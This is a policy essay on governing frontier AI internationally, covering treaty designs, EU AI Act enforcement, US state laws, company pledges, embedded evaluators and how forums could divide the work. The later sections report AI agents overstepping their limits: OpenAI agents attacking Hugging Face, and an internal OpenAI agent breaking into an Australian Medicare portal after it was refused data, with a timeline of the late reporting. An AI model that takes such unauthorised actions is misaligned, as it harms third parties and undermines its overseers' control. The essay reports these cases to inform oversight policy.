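A state that won't accept detailed limits may still accept a looser treaty and add duties later. Villalobos and Maas examine this model, called a framework convention, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*. The main treaty sets out shared aims and general duties, and creates regular meetings and a secretariat. States then negotiate detailed protocols, and each state chooses which to join.

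They argue that a framework could keep the United States, China and developing countries in one system. Without one, they expect the United States and its allies to make a treaty on model safety, and China to lead a rival group that emphasizes sharing AI's benefits. China has since created the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which makes part of this forecast look plausible, but the United States and its allies still have no such treaty.

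The main danger is delay, as the figures that Villalobos and Maas collected show.

| Framework convention | Protocol or later agreement | Time between their entries into force |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | Montreal Protocol | 4 months |
| Biological diversity | Cartagena Protocol | 10 years |
| Biological diversity | Nagoya Protocol | 21 years |
| Climate change | Kyoto Protocol | 11 years |
| Climate change | Paris Agreement | 22 years |

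The ozone protocol was fast because governments negotiated it before the framework took effect and had a fairly small set of chemicals to control. Frontier AI has more uses than those chemicals and a stronger military role, so the slower cases are probably better guides. At the rate Ho and colleagues cite, the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level would fall a hundred-thousandfold in ten years. If a cap took that long, thousands of organizations might be able to exceed it by the time it arrived.

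Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend a hybrid. The main treaty would set detailed duties where states already agree, name the protocols to negotiate next and perhaps set deadlines for them. It could give market access to states that comply. This is better than a framework with only vague promises, although governments may still fail to agree by the deadlines. Some of the prohibitions they suggest, such as one on advanced systems that can plan far ahead, would face more opposition today than incident reporting, because companies already sell AI agents for long tasks.

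### Observers and separate promises

Observer status lets a non-party attend meetings, read proposals and speak, usually without a vote. The United States takes part in Basel Convention meetings this way. For an AI treaty, this would let American engineers explain why a proposed test is flawed before the parties adopt it. But observers can weaken rules they never intend to follow, so the parties should be able to discuss enforcement without them.

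A non-party can also promise to follow part of a treaty or informal agreement. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, China never joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal group of states that restricts missile exports, but agreed in 1992 to adhere to its rules, and Israel also follows them. Members have no common penalty for violations, but the United States has imposed sanctions on China under US law. China's promise gave other governments a standard to cite but did not ensure that China would follow it.

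France refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 but said that it would behave like a party, and it joined in 1992. A US administration could make a similar promise on AI without Senate approval, for example to report serious incidents to treaty members, but a later president could withdraw it just as easily.

Parties sometimes rewrite a treaty to attract an outsider. In 1994 they changed the deep-sea mining rules in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, largely to meet objections from the United States and other industrialized countries. Many of those countries then joined, but the United States has not. Drafters should therefore make a concession to an absent state only if it would improve the treaty even without that state, or if it takes effect only when that state ratifies.

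### Restraint that takes effect only when rivals accept it

Some states might accept limits if they could be sure that their rivals would too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reports that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited China in arguing against a ban on superintelligence. The institute pointed out that, shortly after campaigners called for the ban, the head of Alibaba announced a plan to develop superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. A conditional limit would answer this objection, because American companies wouldn't have to stop until Chinese companies did.

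The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean, was to bind its parties only once every state in the region had ratified it and other conditions were met. But a state could waive these conditions and accept the ban early, as Mexico and others did. Brazil and Chile ratified without the waiver, so the ban did not bind them until they waived the conditions in 1994. By 2002 all 33 countries in the region had joined.

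An AI treaty could give states the same choice. Britain could accept a cap immediately, while the United States and China could each ratify on condition that the other did. Both would commit to the details in advance, and neither would be bound before the other. But a conditional promise requires little of a government until the conditions are met, so a government could make one to appear cooperative while expecting its rival to refuse. The promise would be more credible if the government began reporting its large training runs immediately.

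A treaty can also relax its limits if an outsider exceeds them. After Japan left a naval conference in 1936, Britain, France and the United States agreed to limit battleships to 35,000 tons, with a clause that let them respond to larger ships elsewhere. Japan later refused to say whether it was exceeding that limit, and in 1938 the three governments raised it to 45,000 tons.

The naval treaty's clause helped its members remain in the treaty, but it also let Japan influence how large their ships became. An AI treaty could limit this kind of influence by allowing a higher cap only after the parties had reviewed evidence of the outsider's training run, and by keeping its testing and security rules in force even then. Without such a clause, a party that felt threatened might withdraw altogether, as Finland did from the landmine treaty.

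### Terms for three cases

| | United States outside | China outside | Both outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Few ratifications for reporting and tests; cap suspended until both leaders accept it | United States and the main chip suppliers must ratify; cap depends on China | Few ratifications; no cap at first |
| Trade | Recognize equivalent American rules; no general ban | Recognize Chinese rules if they pass certification | Common tests for models sold in members' markets |
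| Chips | Do not threaten to withhold them | Keep controls, with published conditions for relaxing them | Register chips, but do not start an embargo |
| Gradual commitment | Observer seat, partial promises and certification without ratification | Direct talks with the United States and a conditional cap | A hybrid framework that either leader can join |
| Main danger | American pressure on individual members | Chinese retaliation and a rival bloc | Members split between the two leaders |

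If the United States stayed outside an AI treaty, it could retaliate against members one by one. In August 2025 Donald Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. That October, the United States also threatened tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees against governments that supported a carbon price on shipping. The International Maritime Organization then postponed its vote on the plan by a year. American pressure was not the only reason, since Saudi Arabia and others also opposed the plan. Still, members of an AI treaty would have to expect similar threats.

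Treaty members could agree in advance to help any state that faced retaliation, but they could hardly replace American chips or military protection. They would do better to avoid a trade ban and make it easy for the United States to join. If China joined the treaty, members should also make sure Chinese companies accepted the same tests as everyone else. Otherwise, American officials would have good reason to call the treaty members a rival bloc.

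If the United States joined and China stayed outside, the members would have much more leverage, but China could still retaliate. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, and China blocked exports from the company's factories. Honda had to cut car production, even though Nexperia makes simple chips rather than advanced AI processors. The Netherlands suspended its order in November. Members of a treaty that restricts AI chips should therefore stockpile essential materials and promise to share the burden of any shortages.

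Chip controls also make it easier for China to present the treaty as a way to preserve the American lead. A report for a Dutch government network by China Kennisnetwerk (2026) describes how, over a decade, export controls have changed from an arms control tool into a way to keep economic advantages over rivals. Clear conditions for lifting the controls would weaken China's argument. Without such conditions, China could offer WAICO members its own models, chips and standards, and some countries would probably prefer that to waiting for certification.

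If the United States and China both stayed outside the treaty, its members would have about 18% of the world's AI computing power but would include several important suppliers. They could in theory put pressure on both countries at once by restricting access to Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese chip factories and South Korean memory. But both countries could retaliate together, and either could offer a member better terms to stop cooperating with the others. Existing export-control groups offer limited support, since they decide by consensus and the United States was their leading member "until recently", according to SIPRI.

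This coalition should start with incident reports, common tests and a register of its own chips. It could write a cap into a later protocol, with the American and Chinese conditions already agreed, but it should not give up frontier development while the United States and China both continue. If a serious accident changed either government's mind, the coalition would at least have working inspectors and a text ready to sign.

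## Reaching companies whose home state stays outside

A government can bind a foreign AI company without a treaty if the company wants something on its territory, such as customers. The European Union's AI Act, for example, applies to American and Chinese companies that offer models in the EU. American states can go further, because the leading companies have their offices and staff there. Several companies have also made voluntary promises, and two have agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices. These routes produce tests, reports and some independent scrutiny. However, a company can avoid most of the European rules by not offering a model in the EU, and no route limits how capable a model may become.

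### Who must follow the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Selling access online and publishing the weights both count. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material, and most must also keep technical documentation.

The Act sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must test such a model, including with simulated attacks, and must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that an open licence doesn't exempt a model from these duties. That matters most for Chinese companies, which publish the weights of many of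 their best models.

The duties began in August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into line.

### What the European Commission can do

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to fix or withdraw it, and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, that would be €1.2 billion. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

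The Office sent its first requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security and independent testing, and went to companies including developers of some of the most advanced models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Arab48 reports that some were Chinese.

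A request does not mean a company has broken the law. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined any provider of a general-purpose model or restricted its sales. The newest step under the Act was a ban on apps that create fake nude images of real people, which took effect on 2 December, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*.

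The threat of a fine is therefore still untested, and the Office has few people to carry it out. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The unit can consult a panel of 60 experts, but a company could easily have more people working on one model than the unit has for all models.

### Who signed the code of practice

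Independent experts wrote a code of practice to help companies show that they comply with the Act, and the EU published it in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but the safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The code also adds deadlines to the Act's general duty to report incidents. For example, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

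OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and France's Mistral signed the code. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and no large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

Companies that refuse to sign the code, such as Meta, still have the same legal duties under the AI Act but must show in some other way that they meet them. The refusals are therefore less damaging than they would be for a purely voluntary code, although the AI Office has to do more work to check a company that follows its own method.

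### Models that stay inside the company

The Commission has much less power over a model that a company never offers in Europe. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Its preamble also says the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model only for internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights.

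If the company plans to sell the model, the Commission treats the duties as covering the model's whole life cycle. The Commission can therefore ask how the company tested the model during training, but it may not know there is anything to ask about. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post.

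Tests of a finished product would not have caught that attack. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the danger arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that some of the worst losses of control could happen during internal use, long before release. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour and sells its services as an evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the Hugging Face attack supports it.

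### California, New York and Illinois

California, unlike the EU, is home to the headquarters of OpenAI and Anthropic. Its SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report whenever they release a new frontier model. They must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

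New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also has a frontier AI measure, SB 315.

Older laws may prove more powerful. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He relies on public nuisance law and California's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, and describes the attack as one of 80 known incidents. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them.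 OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified.

SB 53 would have been a poor basis for much of this case because, under that law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, although some cases of a model deceiving its developer also count. A nuisance claim doesn't require death or injury. If Bonta wins, a court could set rules for how OpenAI tests models it has never released, which would be very hard for the Commission to do. But the claims are still allegations, and the case could take years.

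The US Constitution forbids states from making treaties, so California cannot join an AI treaty in America's place. It could share information informally with other governments, but those governments would have no right to it.

### Whether federal law has displaced state law

No federal statute had overridden these state laws by early December 2026, though the Trump administration had tried several other ways to override them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists them. In December 2025 Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funds. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules.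 Neither Trump's order nor the FTC's proposal cancels a state law by itself.

Such pressure can still have an effect. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

Congress could displace the state laws, though in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. A newer bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill, as introduced, would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of the California and New York laws.

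Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-sponsor had not accepted the changes. Democrats will control both houses from January, which makes a complete override of state laws less likely, but Trump could veto a bill that left the states too much power.

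### From Seoul to the White House accord

Companies have also promised to regulate themselves. Twenty eventually joined the 2024 Seoul commitments, under which they were to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counted only twelve companies with published frameworks that year. The commitments had no penalty for companies that failed to publish.

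The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four promises at length. Each company will:

- monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and make sure they do not hack other systems;
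- have an internal team check that these controls work;
- have an independent auditor or evaluator check them too;
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

The accord has stronger outside checks than the Seoul commitments but restrains companies less. It requires them to fix problems but, unlike the Seoul commitments, sets no point at which they must stop. It also specifies no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could pass very different audits.

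No regulator can fine a company just for breaking the accord. But a public promise can have some legal force, because American consumer protection law forbids companies from deceiving the public. Bonta has already argued in his suit that OpenAI's assurances about safety were deceptive. If a company claimed to follow the accord while ignoring its auditor, a state could make a similar argument. A company can reduce this risk by promising less, which is a reason to prefer precise legal duties.

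### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September, Dario Amodei promised independent evaluators access to Anthropic similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

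Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can remove narrowly defined details. METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, for example, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs permission to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine OpenAI's controls. Apollo can see only agreed models and periods, and OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo's researchers can talk to, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can also withhold evidence for security or commercial reasons, but not because it is unfavourable.

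Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of Altman's pledge. He seems right, because an employee can usually talk to colleagues the company has not picked in advance. OpenAI presents the work as support for its commitments under the White House accord, which did not include employee-level access.

Both companies also choose their evaluators, and money can complicate the relationship. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, although the two already run a joint business group. Two dismissed OpenAI employees believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet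 safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

So far there is better evidence of evaluators' access than of results. If Apollo's pilot began on the day of the announcement, it would run until mid-March 2027. The published reports will be more informative if they include findings that embarrass the company or identify questions the evaluators could not answer.

### A model withheld from the EU

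Suppose a company in San Francisco trains a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. It doesn't offer the model in the EU, but its staff keep using it in the US to write code and train a successor. In 2024, Meta likewise announced that it would not release its new models for images and text in the EU, citing uncertainty about European regulation.

| What happens | In the EU | In California |
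|---|---|---|
| The model runs only in the company's American offices | The AI Act's duties on models do not apply | The company must report its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| The model helps run a product sold in Europe | The Commission could argue that the model is on the market | The same duties apply |
| A successor trained on its answers goes on sale in Europe | The successor must comply, and the Commission can ask how the company trained it | The company must publish a report when it releases the successor |
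| An agent based on it breaks into a Paris hospital | French criminal law and claims for damages may apply | The company must report some incidents, and the state may sue |

The largest gap is in the first row. The Commission could still ask about the company's other models, but fining the company for breaching the rules on those models would not bring the withheld model under the Act. The AI Act can also apply to foreign AI systems whose output people use in the EU, but the EU has postponed its main duties for high-risk systems, and ordinary software does not become a high-risk AI system because a model helped write it.

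The hospital would have a legal claim only after the damage was done. French prosecutors would need evidence from servers in the United States, and might struggle to prove a crime if nobody at the company intended the attack. They could ask the American government for help under existing agreements on criminal evidence, but that would be far too slow to stop an attack in progress.

California could act earlier if its officials understood the risk from the company's summary. An embedded evaluator might notice the danger even sooner, but only if the company had invited one and let it examine this model, and neither California nor the evaluator would have to warn France.

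The EU could narrow the gap by requiring any company that sells even one frontier model in Europe to report on the dangerous models it uses elsewhere. A company could then avoid the duty only by leaving the EU market altogether. The United States would probably object that Europe was regulating American laboratories. The Commission would also still have trouble checking reports about models it could not inspect.

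### Whether these routes replace a treaty

One argument for these routes is that they already apply to the companies that matter most, without a vote in the US Senate. The EU can ask OpenAI about its safety tests today, while the Council of Europe convention is still waiting for ratifications. Companies that change their testing for Europe may use the same tests elsewhere, since separate procedures for each market are expensive.

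But control over market access gives the EU only limited leverage. Suppose a company makes €2 billion a year in profit in the EU. It would probably accept tests that cost €50 million to keep that income, but it probably wouldn't give up a new model worth €20 billion elsewhere. These figures are invented, but they show why the EU can more easily require tests and reports than a halt in development.

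A rival government would also want assurances that company rules cannot give. The AI Act excludes military and national security uses, and California cannot inspect the Pentagon's models. Even if every American company followed the White House accord, China would have no right to check. Chinese companies can keep their most capable models in China, outside the European Commission's jurisdiction.

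These routes can therefore do some of what a treaty would do on testing and company reporting. They can at best prepare for limits between rival states, by producing test methods and experienced evaluators that a treaty could later use.

### Whether they encourage governments to stay out

A government might also decide that it does not need a treaty if its companies already promise to behave responsibly. Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", and he signed the accord less than a week after his science adviser rejected a global regulator at the UN. American officials can point to the accord when other countries ask for binding rules.

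But the timing suggests that this is not the main cause. The United States called the UN's work on AI an overreach in February 2026, months before the Commission could enforce its rules on general-purpose models and before the accord existed. American officials mostly object to giving up sovereignty, and would still do so if Europe repealed the AI Act.

Differing foreign and local rules can also lead companies to want common ones. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads an American technology trade group, wants a single national standard because companies find it hard to follow different state laws. Companies facing separate tests in the EU, Japan and California might ask the US government to negotiate a shared one. The fight over federal law suggests they would probably ask for the weakest version, and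 the administration could threaten tariffs instead of negotiating.

Other governments have more to lose by waiting. If Europe suspended the AI Act to make a treaty seem more necessary, it would give up authority it has now for only a chance of American agreement. A better approach is to write the Act's tests and reporting duties so that a treaty could adopt them. The accord offers some support for this, since its signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

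## Assigning each function to a forum

No existing forum can carry out all eight functions of frontier AI governance, so a government has to divide the work among several bodies. None can yet verify a limit on training runs. In the table, "evidence" means a forum has already done the job or something close to it, and "judgement" means the choice depends on how states would probably behave.

| Function | Best existing forum | Fallback if the United States or China is absent | Sign that the choice is failing | Basis |
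|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | *International AI Safety Report* and the UN's Scientific Panel | The same two bodies, using what companies volunteer | Companies refuse to supply evidence, or the writers split along national lines | Evidence |
| Technical standards | ISO and IEC | The same bodies, since neither country has a veto | Regulators write incompatible tests while a draft is pending | Part evidence, part judgement |
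| Incident notification | US-China channel for those two; none for other countries | National reporting laws and direct links between cybersecurity agencies | Victims learn of an attack months later or from the press | Judgement |
| Evaluation of models | Institutes' network | Without the United States, the British institute and the EU's AI Office; without China, tests of published Chinese models | Institutes see new models only after release | Evidence |
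| Limits on development or deployment | US-China dialogue | A cap that waits until both accept it | The two governments still discuss only incidents at the end of 2027 | Judgement |
| Verification of limits | None; national chip registers for now | Registers in the states that are willing | The gap between chips made and chips registered grows | Judgement |
| Control of chips and other inputs | Export controls that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands coordinate | Without the United States, a register but no embargo; without China, the present controls | Smuggled chips make up a growing share of China's total | Evidence |
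| Sharing of benefits and capacity | UN, with WAICO as one supplier | UN programmes with money from the EU, the Gulf states and whichever leader takes part | Poor countries cannot afford to attend, or can get models from only one supplier | Judgement |

### Reasons for the choices

The evidence that a function can proceed without American support is strongest for scientific assessment. The *International AI Safety Report* came out in 2026, reportedly without American backing, and the UN's panel published its first report five months after the United States voted against appointing its members. The case for the institutes' network is nearly as strong, because its members have compared their methods in three joint exercises, and the American and British institutes have tested models before release. China's absence from the network limits testing less than it otherwise would, because Chinese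 companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so any institute can test them, though only after release.

China has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, and export controls are probably part of the reason it doesn't have more. But perhaps a third of China's share came from smuggled chips, and the controls have not led China to accept any limit.

ISO and IEC have a voting procedure that works and have already published a standard for managing AI. They have not yet published a test for dangerous capabilities, so the view that they could write a good one is a judgement. The UN suits the sharing of benefits because the countries that need help belong to it and can explain what they need. WAICO might provide some of the models and training, but nobody knows yet what it can pay for.

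The US-China dialogue is the best place to discuss limits only because it includes both necessary states. Verification has no forum, and a national chip register is only preparation for one. Assigning incident notification to the US-China channel is the least satisfactory choice, since that channel leaves out every other country that an escaped agent might attack.

### One central body or many

The eight functions are spread over many bodies, and some researchers have asked whether one organization should take charge instead. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws on the history of trade, environmental and other agreements to address this question.

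They found that a central body has more power. Environmental negotiators, for example, have avoided trade measures for fear of conflict with WTO rules. A central body is also cheaper to run and to attend, and it is less likely to contradict itself. The Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace ozone-damaging chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases and so created a problem for the climate treaties. The protocol's parties took decades to agree to phase them down.

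However, large bodies are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The round of trade talks that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to produce a 38% cut. This comparison exaggerates the effect of size, because the later talks also covered services and intellectual property. Cihon and colleagues also warn that if a central body fails, everything in it fails together, and that lobbyists have only one organization to win over. But separate bodies favour rich states and companies, which can afford to send people to all of them.

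Strict rules can also put states off joining. Negotiators gave the Paris Agreement on climate change few legal obligations so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States later left anyway. Cihon and colleagues think a well-designed central body with a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation".

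For now, American opposition to a global regulator is close to a decisive reason against centralizing frontier AI governance, because a central body could have strong rules or the United States as a member, but probably not both. The argument for centralization is stronger for functions that depend on each other daily, such as counting chips and inspecting the data centres that hold them.

In the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Klein and Patrick expect a regime complex, a loose set of separate bodies, and give three reasons why it suits AI. Different bodies can work on different problems at the same time, each can have the members its problem requires, and they can begin without a treaty. Klein and Patrick also admit that nobody coordinates these bodies, so they may duplicate some work and neglect the rest. They regard cyberspace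 governance as a warning, because disagreement among the major powers has left it extremely fragmented.

*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) described a regime complex at a very early stage. Two years later, Geith and colleagues examined more than a hundred institutions. According to a summary by Guey and colleagues, no institution has authority over the rest, they are concentrated in Europe, and their functions differ only weakly. The weak differences in function count against Klein and Patrick's first reason, since a hundred bodies doing much the same thing are not dividing the labour in practice. But the mapping covers AI in general, and far fewer of these bodies deal with frontier models. It also leaves out the newest ones, such as WAICO.

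*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) accepts that overlapping institutions govern commercial AI, but raises a deeper objection about the most advanced AI. American chip controls and China's drive for self-sufficiency are rival security policies, and the paper argues that no better arrangement of forums would reconcile them. This is convincing for chip controls, which one side uses against the other, but less so for incident warnings, because the two governments agreed to set up a channel for them less than a year after the paper appeared.

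### Forum shopping and duplication

When several forums cover a subject, a state can engage in forum shopping by choosing the one most likely to give it what it wants. Cihon and colleagues write that a state may move an issue to another body, abandon a body, create a new one, or set existing ones against each other. The United States has led most of the successful attempts. China's creation of WAICO is a recent example of forum shopping in AI. Companies also shop for forums. In 2020, leading AI firms had representatives in an OECD expert group but did not seem to give UN meetings the same priority.

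Forum shopping can break a deadlock. Campaigners against landmines left a stalled UN process and got their ban in Ottawa, although the United States, Russia and China did not join it. *The complex effects of regime complexity* (2025) argues that whether overlap between forums helps or harms depends on why states turn it into open conflict. For frontier AI, a useful check is whether the new forum includes the state whose behaviour has to change. Moving incident reports from the UN to the US-China channel passes this check for attacks between those two countries, but moving talks on a training cap to a group that includes neither country fails it.

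The main problem with duplication is the extra work it creates. Every new body competes for the same few experts, and small countries struggle to attend all the meetings. From January 2027, a large developer could also have to report the same incident separately to California, New York and the EU, each with its own deadline. These repeated reports add little, but having two institutes test the same model can be useful because one may catch the other's mistake.

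### How to link the forums

Shared definitions are the easiest way to connect the forums. In May 2027, the UN's Global Dialogue could adopt the OECD's definitions of AI incidents and hazards instead of spending a year writing its own. Governments with different deadlines would then still count the same events.

A common incident form would build on this. The first page might record when the event happened, whose computers the agent entered, which company ran the agent, whether it is still active and whom to call. A second, confidential page would describe the software flaw and go only to people who can repair it. A company could fill out the form once and send it to every regulator that required it. Each government would keep its own rules about who must report and how quickly.

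Cross-recognition of evaluations means one country accepts another's test results. Suppose the British institute tests whether a new American model could help someone build a biological weapon. Japan could accept the result if it knew which tools the model had and how many attempts it got, and could repeat a small part of the test. Japan's acceptance should lapse when the company trains the model further, because the result would then describe a different model.

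China and the United States are unlikely to accept each other's test results on secret models soon, but they could start with a model whose weights anyone can download. An institute in each country would test it separately, and the two would compare scores. If the scores differed widely, the institutes would learn why before anything important depended on the results.

Someone also has to monitor how the forums work together. Cihon and colleagues suggest checking regularly whether the bodies' rules conflict, whether the bodies act to complement each other, and whether anyone is filling the gaps. They propose that the OECD's AI observatory or the UN's board of agency heads review the results. Today such a review would find at least one large gap, since no body is preparing to verify a limit on training.

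### Why scientific assessment has two bodies

Two forums can sometimes do a job better than one. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) argues this for scientific assessment. The paper followed a workshop that Carnegie and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative held in July 2024.

A report is more likely to influence governments if they helped write it, but their involvement takes time and may weaken the conclusions. A full cycle of IPCC reports takes five to seven years. At that pace, an assessment of frontier AI would describe models no longer in use. Scientists working independently can be much faster, but governments may ignore them. Countries also want different things from a report. Many care as much about the benefits of AI as about its dangers, and Ireland's representative complained that the interim *International AI Safety Report*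 was too negative.

Pouget and colleagues therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad report with its member states over several years. Independent scientists would produce an annual report on the risks of advanced AI. The two teams could share advisers, attend each other's meetings and hold joint events, but neither would control the other.

There are now two reports, but they aren't quite the two that Pouget and colleagues wanted. The UN panel's experts serve in a personal capacity and report every year. This is close to the scientist-led UN process that Pouget and colleagues advised against, because they thought it might cover serious risks less fully without gaining the political support that comes from involving governments. The UN instead gave governments a separate forum for discussion, the Global Dialogue. It is too early to know whether discussing a report there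 will commit governments to its findings as much as writing it would have.

The annual report on advanced AI has continued, but Britain still provides its secretariat. Pouget and colleagues suggested three permanent hosts, each with a weakness. The institutes' network had an uncertain future, the OECD was somewhat exclusive, and the International Science Council, a non-governmental body, had less secure funding. Yoshua Bengio's roles in both reports provide the kind of link they recommended, but also make the reports less independent of each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

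### The OpenAI agent in Australia

A breach in Australia showed the need for a better way to report incidents. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health body, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme, and opened public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government gave to parliament.

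| Date in Australia | Days after the breach | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August | 54 | By now, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | 84 | Staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, see the email |
| 15 September | 88 | They confirm the flaw, alert the Australian Signals Directorate (the digital intelligence agency) and take the portal offline |
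| 19 September | 92 | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute find out |
| 24 September | 97 | The public finds out |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the breach to 18 June and its discovery to 11 August, probably because of the time difference with California.

No forum could have carried a warning in the first 54 days, because neither OpenAI nor Australia seems to have noticed the breach. OpenAI found it only when it reviewed past activity by its agents. A forum could have shortened only the 29 days after that discovery.

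The institutes' network was the best-placed AI forum in August, since Australia and the United States both belong to it. If OpenAI had told the American institute about the breach, the institute could have called its Australian counterpart the same day. But the network exists to compare tests, and nobody had given it the job of relaying incident reports. The US-China channel did not exist yet and would not have included Australia. The UN's panel could study the case only afterwards. California's 15-day reporting deadline would have fallen on 27 August, but the state's law probably didn't cover a breach that injured nobody, and the report would have gone to California's government rather than Australia's.

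The quickest realistic route was probably through ordinary channels, with OpenAI notifying an American cybersecurity agency and that agency notifying the Australian Signals Directorate. The two countries' agencies already work together closely. With a 72-hour deadline, the notice would have arrived by 15 August. Even if Australia had reacted no faster than it did in September, the portal would have been offline around 20 August.

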